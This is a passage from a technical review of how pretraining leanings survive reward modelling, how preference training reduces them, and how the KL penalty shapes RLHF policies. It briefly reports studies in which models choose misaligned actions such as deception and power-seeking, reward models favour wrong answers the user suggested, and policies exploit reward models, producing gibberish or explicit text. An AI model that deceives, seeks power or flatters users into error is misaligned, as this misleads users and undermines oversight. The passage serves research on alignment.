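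In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant. Training raised the Gemma-based model's scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while it raised the Llama-based model's scores for "families" and "marriages". The comparisons therefore carried some information about these values, which moved the two models closer together. But both models trained on the same human choices, so any remaining disagreement means that at least one of them departs from what those choices support.

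The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the number did. Christian and colleagues estimate that reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons or more, far more than the 5,000 four-way choices used to train GPT-2 to write in a cheerful style. The difference is probably because those labelers judged cheerfulness directly, whereas nobody collected these comparisons to measure how people value love relative to freedom.

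Even training on 106,000 comparisons did not close the gap for a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. It favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based model, and in the Skywork runs its distance from the Llama-based model seemed, if anything, to grow. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their method kept the network's next-token output and added a term to preserve its ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the leaning.

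All the controlled runs used small models and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training the whole network might remove more of the leaning. The training curves also come from a single prompt, and agency and communion are only two of many values that pretraining could affect.

The most serious limitation is the focus on one-word answers, which people rarely want. The 2025 paper used an automated search to find high-scoring replies of several tokens and got qualitatively similar results, but those replies are still far from ordinary ones. Christian and colleagues expect the bias to reach language models tuned with these reward models, but they base this on the list of top-scoring tokens and did not tune a policy to check.

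### Base-model differences in tuned policies

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied tuned policies in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They told a language model how many stars out of five a speaker would give someone's cake, poem or presentation, and asked which of eight phrases the speaker would use. They then used a statistical model of polite speech to estimate how much weight the answers gave to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across.

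The experiments started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. There were eight runs, one for each combination of model, preference dataset (of two) and algorithm, which was either proximal policy optimization (PPO) or direct preference optimization (DPO). The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset mattered, and the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic led to more weight on kindness. But Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did with either dataset and either algorithm, and the two models did not converge.

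The one exception was PPO's effect on the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to project. All four PPO runs ended at about 0.7, whereas DPO left Qwen close to 1 and Llama lower. Training lasted only one pass through the data, so longer runs might have converged further. The developers had also already fine-tuned both models, so the experiment shows that the starting model matters but not how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

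A reward model's size and its developer's training can affect a trait more than whether its base model is Qwen or Llama. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how often reward models preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions they otherwise got right. Among three models from the same training pipeline, the rate was 24% for the one built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 31% for the one built on a Llama model of the same size, and 43% for the one built on a much smaller Qwen model. The rate was 58% for a reward model that another developer had built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

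### Correcting the leaning with labels

Training on more preference comparisons reduces the inherited leaning in some cases, as the Llama and Gemma runs show. Comparisons that target the value in question should reduce it with fewer of them, since they supply information that ordinary comparisons lack.

The closest test, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), studied policies rather than reward models. It used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The researchers first used supervised training to produce eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B, with leanings that ranged from completely Republican to almost completely Democratic, and then tried to restore an even balance. A second round of supervised training restored balance from every starting point when the examples were split roughly evenly between the parties.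 With DPO, an even split left the models close to where they had started, and removing an extreme leaning required a clear majority of examples from the other side. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance from certain starting points with any mixture of examples.

DPO probably fails with balanced examples because it measures each response against a reference policy. Equal numbers of opposing comparisons cancel out, so the policy stays at the reference and keeps its leaning. The same comparisons would push a separate reward model towards scoring both answers equally. Targeted labels may therefore work better on reward models than these results suggest, but this prediction comes from the loss function and still needs to be tested.

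A leaning from pretraining may also be harder to remove than one that fine-tuning added. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust.

Fein and colleagues tried editing the reward model directly. To reduce its bias against hedged answers, they averaged its internal features separately over answers with and without a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", took the difference between the averages as a direction, and removed the features' component along that direction before computing the score. Similar edits reduced biases about length and the order of options. With all the edits combined, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed for agreement with the user because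 it removed the good kind of agreement along with the bad. A leaning towards communion might be equally hard to isolate, since labelers often intend the reward model to prefer kind replies.

### Changing the pretraining data

Developers could instead change what the network learns during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) was an early attempt. Christian and colleagues say it built human preferences into pretraining and got better results than aligning the model afterwards. They also cite 2025 work that reduced the risk from adversarial attacks by filtering the pretraining data, although that is a different goal from changing a model's values.

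In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on behaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on unfiltered text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

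| Pretraining text | Questions the documents were based on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to questions that no documents covered. All four models then went through the same supervised training and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. On the first set of questions, with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time.

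This is strong evidence that differences from pretraining can survive a large amount of preference data. It also fits the toy example, because the fine-tuning's safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. But the model pretrained on text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, developers can't predict a tuned model's values from the values in its pretraining text alone.

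It is also unclear how early the change has to come. Tice and colleagues report that adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, which would let developers modify an existing model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that intervening from the first token changed which values a model prioritized and improved its choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but intervening only late in training did little. The two projects used different training text and different tests, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

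Pretraining from scratch takes a lot of computation. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, for a model that is small by current standards. Most developers who train open reward models start from someone else's network, so their easiest option is to choose a different one. Switching can also improve performance. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 used Llama 3 models, and that the best alternative of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%.

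Switching the reward model to a different base model, however, replaces one set of inherited leanings with another and may create a mismatch with the policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), PPO performed significantly worse when the reward model and the policy had started from different models. Starting both from the same model avoids this problem, but the reward model then has the same inherited leanings as the reference policy in the KL penalty.

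## The KL penalty and the policy it aims at

The third premise of the argument for a pretrained start is that a KL penalty keeps the tuned policy among responses of the kind on which the reward model learned. The penalised reward for a response is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If training has made a response ten times as probable as under the reference policy, its reward falls by 2.3β; if a tenth as probable, it rises by 2.3β. On average, the deduction is β times the KL divergence. Implementations usually compute the deduction token by token, as *Safe RLHF* (2023) does, and the log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the whole response.

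### Why maximising the reward alone fails

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty in 2019:

- It acts as an entropy bonus, which is a reward for keeping responses varied.
- It keeps the policy near the responses for which the reward model is valid.
- In the style tasks, it keeps the text coherent and on topic, since labelers judged only how cheerful or descriptive the text was.

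Even if the reward model never made a mistake, a KL penalty would be useful for keeping the policy's replies varied. Suppose one reply scores 3.0 and a hundred others score 2.9. The policy with the highest expected reward gives the top reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They cite earlier work in which training on reward alone made text less fluent and less diverse, in tasks from translation to writing code. They argue that variety matters even in translation, where users may seem to want only the single best output, because a spread of answers also gives a measure of the policy's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often poor.

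Collapse also exaggerates small differences in people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. An accurate reward model scores the majority's choice slightly higher, and a policy that maximises this reward always gives that response.

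### The best policy under the penalty

With the penalty, the best policy is normally a spread of responses, and there is an exact formula for it. Ziegler and colleagues state the formula without proof, but the proof is short. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes it as a known result. For a single prompt, training maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

1. Since r(y) is equal to β log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit inside one logarithm: J(π) = β Σ_y π(y) log [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)].
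2. The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum. Dividing each product by Z gives a proper probability distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. Substituting Z π*(y) for the product gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Z depends on the rewards and the reference policy but not on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself.

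The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows the result for a reference policy that gives a poor reply 90% of the time, a fair one 9% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time.

| | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
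| Reference × exp(r/β), β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Reference × exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 4.03 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

At β = 1, the optimum is 0.33 nats from the reference policy, and the mean reward is 0.63, up from 0.12. At β = 0.5, it is 2.84 nats away, and the mean reward is 2.28.

Training stops there because all three replies have the same penalised reward, 0.30 at β = 1. The poor reply scores 0 and gains 0.30 because it has become less probable. The fair reply scores 1 and loses 0.70, and the excellent one scores 3 and loses 2.70. No reply is better than the average, so a policy gradient no longer makes any of them more probable.

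In this formula, a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability however high its reward. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because Z absorbs the constant, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave the reward's zero point undetermined. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

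A small β can move the optimum far outside the range of the reference policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with points on a plane in place of text. The reference distribution is a set of bell-shaped clusters, and the reward is how far to the right a point lies. Under the formula, a cluster with variance 1 moves one unit to the right at β = 1 and ten units at β = 0.1. The original cluster has practically no points ten units out, so a reward model would have to extrapolate there.

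### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence and then rescales. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the fit to the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive. The reference policy gives a risky joke 80% of the time and a plain answer 20% of the time. The joke has a 25% chance of being inoffensive, and the plain answer has a 100% chance. At β = 1, the weights are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the optimal policy gives each reply half the time. This is the probability of each reply under the reference policy, given that the reply turned out to be inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the chances are squared and the joke falls to 20%, as if two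 independent judges had both found the reply inoffensive. Lowering β therefore has the same effect as counting the same evidence more times.

This reading involves two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. Korbak and colleagues and the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) both distinguish them. The penalty measures the divergence from the policy to the reference policy, while training as a whole minimises the divergence from the policy to π*. At the optimum for β = 1 in the table, the first is 0.33 nats and the second is zero.

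The Bayesian reading also separates two ways training can go wrong. The target π* may be bad, because the reward is wrong or β is badly chosen, or training may fail to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues' results include an example of the second problem. They used the Amazon review classifier as a known reward, and estimated the optimal policy's score by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting them by exp(r/β). After the usual 2 million training samples, the tuned policies scored well below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. They couldn't make the estimate at larger KL divergences, because the continuations with the largest weights are too rare under the reference policy to appear in a sample of practical size.

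Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence leads to collapse, whereas other methods that minimise a divergence from a target work well even though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They infer that the divergence must account for the success. This is a persuasive explanation of why text stays fluent and varied, but the target still depends on the reward. A policy trained on the divergence alone would stay at the reference policy and learn nothing about what people prefer. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view gives little guidance on choosing β.

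### From the same formula to direct preference optimization

The formula for the optimum also gives the reward in terms of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the table's example at β = 1, the log ratios of the three replies are −0.30, 0.70 and 2.70. Adding log Z, which is 0.30, to each gives back the rewards of 0, 1 and 3.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Only the difference between two rewards matters in the Bradley–Terry model, and both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z(x), which nobody can compute for real text, cancels out. The predicted probability that people prefer y_w to y_l is then

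P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Training adjusts the policy to minimise −log P over the comparisons. The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so d is 0 and P is 50%. If 73% of people prefer y_w, the loss is lowest when d is 1. To reach that value, the policy must multiply the reference policy's odds of y_w over y_l by 2.7 at β = 1, or by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A smaller β therefore moves the policy further from the reference, just as it does with an explicit penalty.

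*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of π_ref. This implicit constraint is weaker than an explicit penalty when comparisons are scarce. If everyone who judged a pair chose y_w, as must happen when only one person judged it, the loss keeps falling as d grows and has no minimum at any finite distance from the reference policy. Only the other training examples and the end of training then limit how far the policy moves from the reference. The loss also includes only responses in the comparisons, whereas the explicit penalty applies to whatever the policy currently generates. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well its policies generalise beyond the training data compared with policies trained on an explicit reward model.

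### What the reference policy carries over

The reference policy acts as a prior, so it affects the optimal policy even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference policy gives B nine times as often as A. A perfect reward model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds of A over B are (1/9) × 1.5, or 1/6, so it gives A, the answer most people prefer, only 14% of the time.

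A lower β gives the reward more weight, and the share of A reaches 60% when β is about 0.16. But the same β applies to every prompt, and the reference policy's preference varies from prompt to prompt. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A if 60% of people always prefer it.

| Reference policy's share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.156 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 93% |
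| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

No value of β gives 60% in every row. At β = 1, the policy matches people's preferences only when the reference policy is evenly split. As β falls towards zero, every row approaches 100%.

Xiao and colleagues derive this bias and call its extreme form preference collapse. If the reference policy never gives a particular answer, the optimal policy never does either, however many people prefer it. They also show that replacing KL with another divergence in the same general family doesn't remove the bias, because the formula for the optimal policy still multiplies by the reference policy's probabilities. Stopping training early doesn't remove it either, because the target is biased.

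How much this matters depends on whether a policy should give answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. On a question of taste or politics, a policy that almost always gives one side's answer misrepresents people's opinions. But if the 40% who chose B had overlooked a factual error in it, a policy that matched their share would give users a wrong answer 40% of the time. The comparisons used in training don't record whether people disagreed because their opinions differed or because some of them made a mistake.

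The evidence that the bias is large in real models is also weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt and found that the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that this is partly because the responses differ in length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 40-token reply is about a million times less probable than a 20-token one, even if both express the same opinion. But a political view or a preference for tea over coffee can be worded in many ways, and the probability that the policy expresses it is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Comparing two individual responses therefore probably makes a view look rarer in the policy's output than it is.

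### Why an entropy bonus is not enough

An entropy bonus would also prevent collapse, without any reference policy. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) log π(y), is highest when a policy spreads its probability evenly. The KL penalty contains it:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ_y π(y) log π_ref(y)

The last sum is the average log probability that the reference policy gives to the tuned policy's responses, so it favours text that is likely under the reference policy. Without that sum, the optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), and any two strings of tokens with the same reward are equally likely.

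Language has far too many bad strings for this to work. In the earlier count of 24-token continuations, there were about 10⁷³ bad ones for every good one. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, a reward model would have to score good text at least 168 points above gibberish to give the two equal total probability. With the KL penalty, the reference policy already gives gibberish extremely low probability, so the reward model doesn't need to penalise it so heavily.

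Ziegler and colleagues tried replacing the KL penalty with either no penalty or an entropy bonus, using the review classifier as the reward. With no penalty, the model continued three different excerpts from novels with the same string, in both samples printed for each: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With an entropy bonus, the samples varied but were still strings of words such as "instantly" and "overwhelmingly" mixed with the name Liam. Both models scored about +8.0, which means the classifier gave their text a 99.97% probability of being positive. Only the KL penalty, which kept the model close to natural language, produced readable text.

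The review classifier had probably never had to judge gibberish. A reward model that scored gibberish correctly would make the KL penalty less important for fluency. Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with an entropy term and found that the damage to fluency varied between models. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, perplexity was 2,344 with the entropy term and about 7 with the KL penalty. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

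They then applied the entropy term only to responses that were probable enough under the reference policy, and applied a KL penalty to the rest. This reduced their measure of the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for OPT. The method was designed to remove the reference policy's bias, but it still relied on that policy to identify natural text.

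### Other ways to limit change

Training runs often combine several restraints that limit different things. PPO's clipping applies to each update separately, so it doesn't limit the total change. If each batch could raise a response's probability by 5%, a hundred batches could raise it by a factor of about 130.

The same applies to a KL penalty whose reference policy changes during training. Xiong and colleagues always measure the distance from the initial model, but they describe other work that resets the reference to the policy from the previous round. If each round reaches its optimum with the same rewards, the factors of exp(r/β) multiply, so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Two rounds at β = 1 would take the policy in the earlier table to (0.16, 0.12, 0.72), the optimum for β = 0.5. Xiong and colleagues observe that resetting the reference resembles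 ordinary policy-gradient training on a reward without a penalty. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) also measures the divergence from a recent policy, the one that generated the sample. The aim is to keep updates stable when samples come from an outdated copy of the policy, rather than to stay near a pretrained model.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is better at excluding strange text than at preserving variety. Suppose a policy writes normal text 99% of the time and otherwise writes a gibberish string to which the reference policy gives a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The usual penalty is about 2.2 nats, nearly all of it from the gibberish. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is only 0.01 nats, because it averages over the reference policy's responses, which almost never include that string. But if the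 reference policy writes in two equally common styles and the tuned policy drops one completely, the usual penalty is only 0.69 nats, while the divergence in the other direction is infinite.

Some developers also continue to train on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT to repair drops in performance on public language benchmarks, according to *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). This training uses the usual next-token loss, weighted by its own coefficient, γ. Because the loss averages over existing documents, it works much like a KL penalty in the other direction, with the training text in place of the reference policy. It discourages the model from forgetting how to predict those documents but doesn't directly constrain how the model answers a new prompt. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow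 instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the KL penalty was still necessary. Even with pretraining text mixed in, people gave poor ratings to the model trained with a KL coefficient of 0.

Finally, developers can train without a penalty and stop once the policy has moved a certain distance, but this gives a different policy from the one that training with a penalty aims at for the same distance. Suppose the reference policy from the earlier table trains by exact policy gradients, in very small steps and without a penalty, and stops at 0.33 nats. It gives the excellent reply only 2.5% of the time, compared with 15% at the optimum for β = 1, and its mean reward is 0.46 rather than 0.63. The fair reply gets most of the early gain because the policy gives it more often than the excellent one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes work that found the same advantage in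 practice. At the same KL divergence, training with a penalty earned more reward from the reward model, but it did not produce more of the quality that the reward model was meant to measure. The difference between these two results depends on the reward model's errors.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues varied how far a small GPT-2 could move from its starting point when the review classifier supplied the reward. As the model moved further, its reward rose and its text became less natural. Setting the penalty's strength therefore means trading reward against natural text. The labelers judged only style, so their choices don't determine the right balance.

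In these experiments, runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore fixed a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 9, e is −0.1, and β falls by 1%. If the policy is at 15, e would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 adjustments to double, so one unusual batch has little effect on it. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. How much the policy can change within these targets depends on what has to change. For summaries, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

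*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most recent implementations had dropped the controller in favor of a fixed coefficient. Its experiments used β = 0.05 with smaller reward models and 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter ones, on the grounds that a policy is less able to exploit the errors of a better reward model. For InstructGPT, people's ratings were highest at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and clearly worse at 0 and at 2. Some later training on verifiable rewards drops the penalty, and *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that small models trained on mathematics did about as well with a coefficient of 0 as with 0.001.

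These numbers can't be compared directly because the reward models had different scales. Comparing KL divergences avoids this problem, but two policies with the same divergence from the reference can still differ greatly in quality.

### A reversed sign

An accident during the GPT-2 experiments separated the penalty's effect from the reward's. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in the sentiment task. They say that this would normally produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Reversing both terms in the formula for R would reward the policy for moving away from natural language. They probably mean that the penalty's sign changed twice and ended up correct, since they report that the model was still being held close to natural language while it learned to be negative. In effect,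 it trained on

−r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The optimal policy for this objective is proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(−r(x, y)/β), which combines the same prior with the opposite evidence. With the three replies in the earlier table and β = 0.5, this policy would give the poor reply about 99% of the time.

The labelers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested that any labeler should be able to stop a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

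The penalty worked as intended throughout. The reference policy had learned from web pages and novels, where explicit scenes are as much a part of natural text as cheerful ones. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from that mixture, but the reward alone determines which part of it becomes more common. The penalty can preserve fluency, but it can't make the text good. The samples produced without the penalty were less dangerous in one respect, because anyone could see at a glance that something had gone wrong, while a fluent policy trained on a subtly mistaken reward may look normal.

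## How much change a given KL divergence permits

Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policy a KL divergence of about 10 nats from GPT-2 for cheerful continuations and 6 nats for descriptive ones. Figures like these are easier to interpret as the divergence needed to make some kind of response more common.

### The cost of making an event more likely

Take any kind of response, such as replies that contain an insult, and call its appearance an event. The reference policy produces it with probability p and the tuned policy with probability q. The KL divergence then splits into three parts:

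KL(π ‖ π_ref) = d(q, p) + q × K₁ + (1 − q) × K₀

where d(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

K₁ is the divergence between the two policies' responses when the event occurs, and K₀ is the divergence when it doesn't. Neither can be negative. Both are zero if the tuned policy changes how often the event occurs but preserves the relative probabilities of responses within each case, so d(q, p) is the smallest divergence that allows the change. The table gives this minimum in nats.

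| Probability under the reference policy | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Made certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 2.2 | 22.7 | 114 | 230 |

If an event has probability p under the reference policy, making it certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats, so an event ten times as rare requires only 2.3 nats more. With 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference policy does in more than 4.5 of every 100,000 responses, or do half the time something that the reference policy does once in 2 billion responses. With 6 nats, the threshold for certainty is about 1 in 400.

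The way to make an event certain with the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy is to keep drawing responses from that policy until one qualifies. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this procedure rewind-and-repeat. If each draw qualifies with probability p, the procedure takes 1/p draws on average and its KL divergence is ln(1/p) nats, so a policy at 10 nats can be as selective as picking one response out of 22,000. A related rule holds for importance sampling, the reweighting method that Ziegler and colleagues used to estimate the best possible reward. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates an earlier theorem that the critical number of samples is the exponential of the KL divergence, which is 22,000 at 10 nats and 485 million at 20.

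In the earlier example of a 24-token reply, the most likely wording had a probability of about 1 in 200,000, so using that wording every time would require a KL divergence of 12.3 nats. A policy limited to ten nats can therefore completely change what kind of continuation it writes, but it still has to vary the wording.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward also defines a policy, and its distance from the reference policy has a simple formula. Let u be the share of reference responses that a given response outscores. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹). The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

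KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the sample that a reward model scores highest out of n gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Even 1.8 nats permits a large change. The best of 16 samples can outscore a fresh sample from the reference policy up to 94% of the time, because the highest-scoring of all 17 samples has a 16 in 17 chance of being among the original 16.

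Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its derivation assumes that no response appears twice among the n samples. If there are only two possible responses, equally likely, and one is better, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain. That is a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so it is negligible for long replies and small n but can be large for short factual replies. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was far too high even at n of about 20. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the reference policy's probability for the chosen response. Comparisons that relied on the old formula will have understated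 how much reward best-of-n gains per nat.

Two policies at the same KL divergence can give a rare behaviour very different probabilities. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of a response by at most n, so best-of-1,000 raises a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most 1 in 1,000. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could raise it to about 48% at the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats.

### Averages that hide large changes

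Training logs often record the KL divergence per token. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. That average might come from many small changes, since moving an even choice between two tokens to 57% against 43% adds about 0.01 nats. It might also come from one large change at the start, after which the tuned policy continues exactly as the reference policy would. Neither the average nor the total distinguishes these cases, and a mild change of style can add up to a large total over a long reply. But only the total shows how rare an event the policy could have made certain.

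Averaging KL divergence over prompts also hides large changes that affect only a few of them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that researchers report the average over a set of prompts. If training makes a one-in-a-million behaviour certain on 0.1% of prompts and changes nothing else, the average is 0.014 nats, which looks like no change. An evaluation on 100 random prompts would include an affected one less than 10% of the time.

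The penalty is more sensitive to the change than the reported average is, because training applies it to each response. At β = 0.1, the change lowers the reward by 1.38 points on every prompt where it happens, so it is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the new behaviour at least that much higher. But a controller that adjusts β to hit a target KL, as in the 2019 style experiments, responds only to the average, so it would hardly change β.

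### Estimating the divergence from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples of the tuned policy. Let ℓ be the log ratio, log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], for a sampled response or token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to a tuned policy of (0.9, 0.1) and a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5), whose true divergence is 0.37 nats.

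| Estimator | Common response | Rare response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = ℓ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 = ℓ²/2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 = exp(−ℓ) + ℓ − 1 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The k1 and k3 estimators are both right on average. k1, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, can be negative for an unlucky sample. k3, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-Math, is never negative, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. Suppose the reference policy gives two replies equally often, and the tuned policy gives one of them only once in a million responses. The true divergence is 0.69 nats. A thousand samples will nearly always contain only the common reply, and the k3 estimate will then be 0.19. k3 is still right on average because its value is about 500,000 on the rare occasions when the other reply appears.

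Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator. At each position in a sampled response, they compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary, instead of using only the token the policy picked. The estimate is right on average, can't be negative, and has a variance no higher than k1's. It was steadier in tests on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. Using the same idea in training made runs more consistent and more often produced models with the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The method accounts for an unlikely token even if no sample contains it, but not for what the policy would have written after that token.

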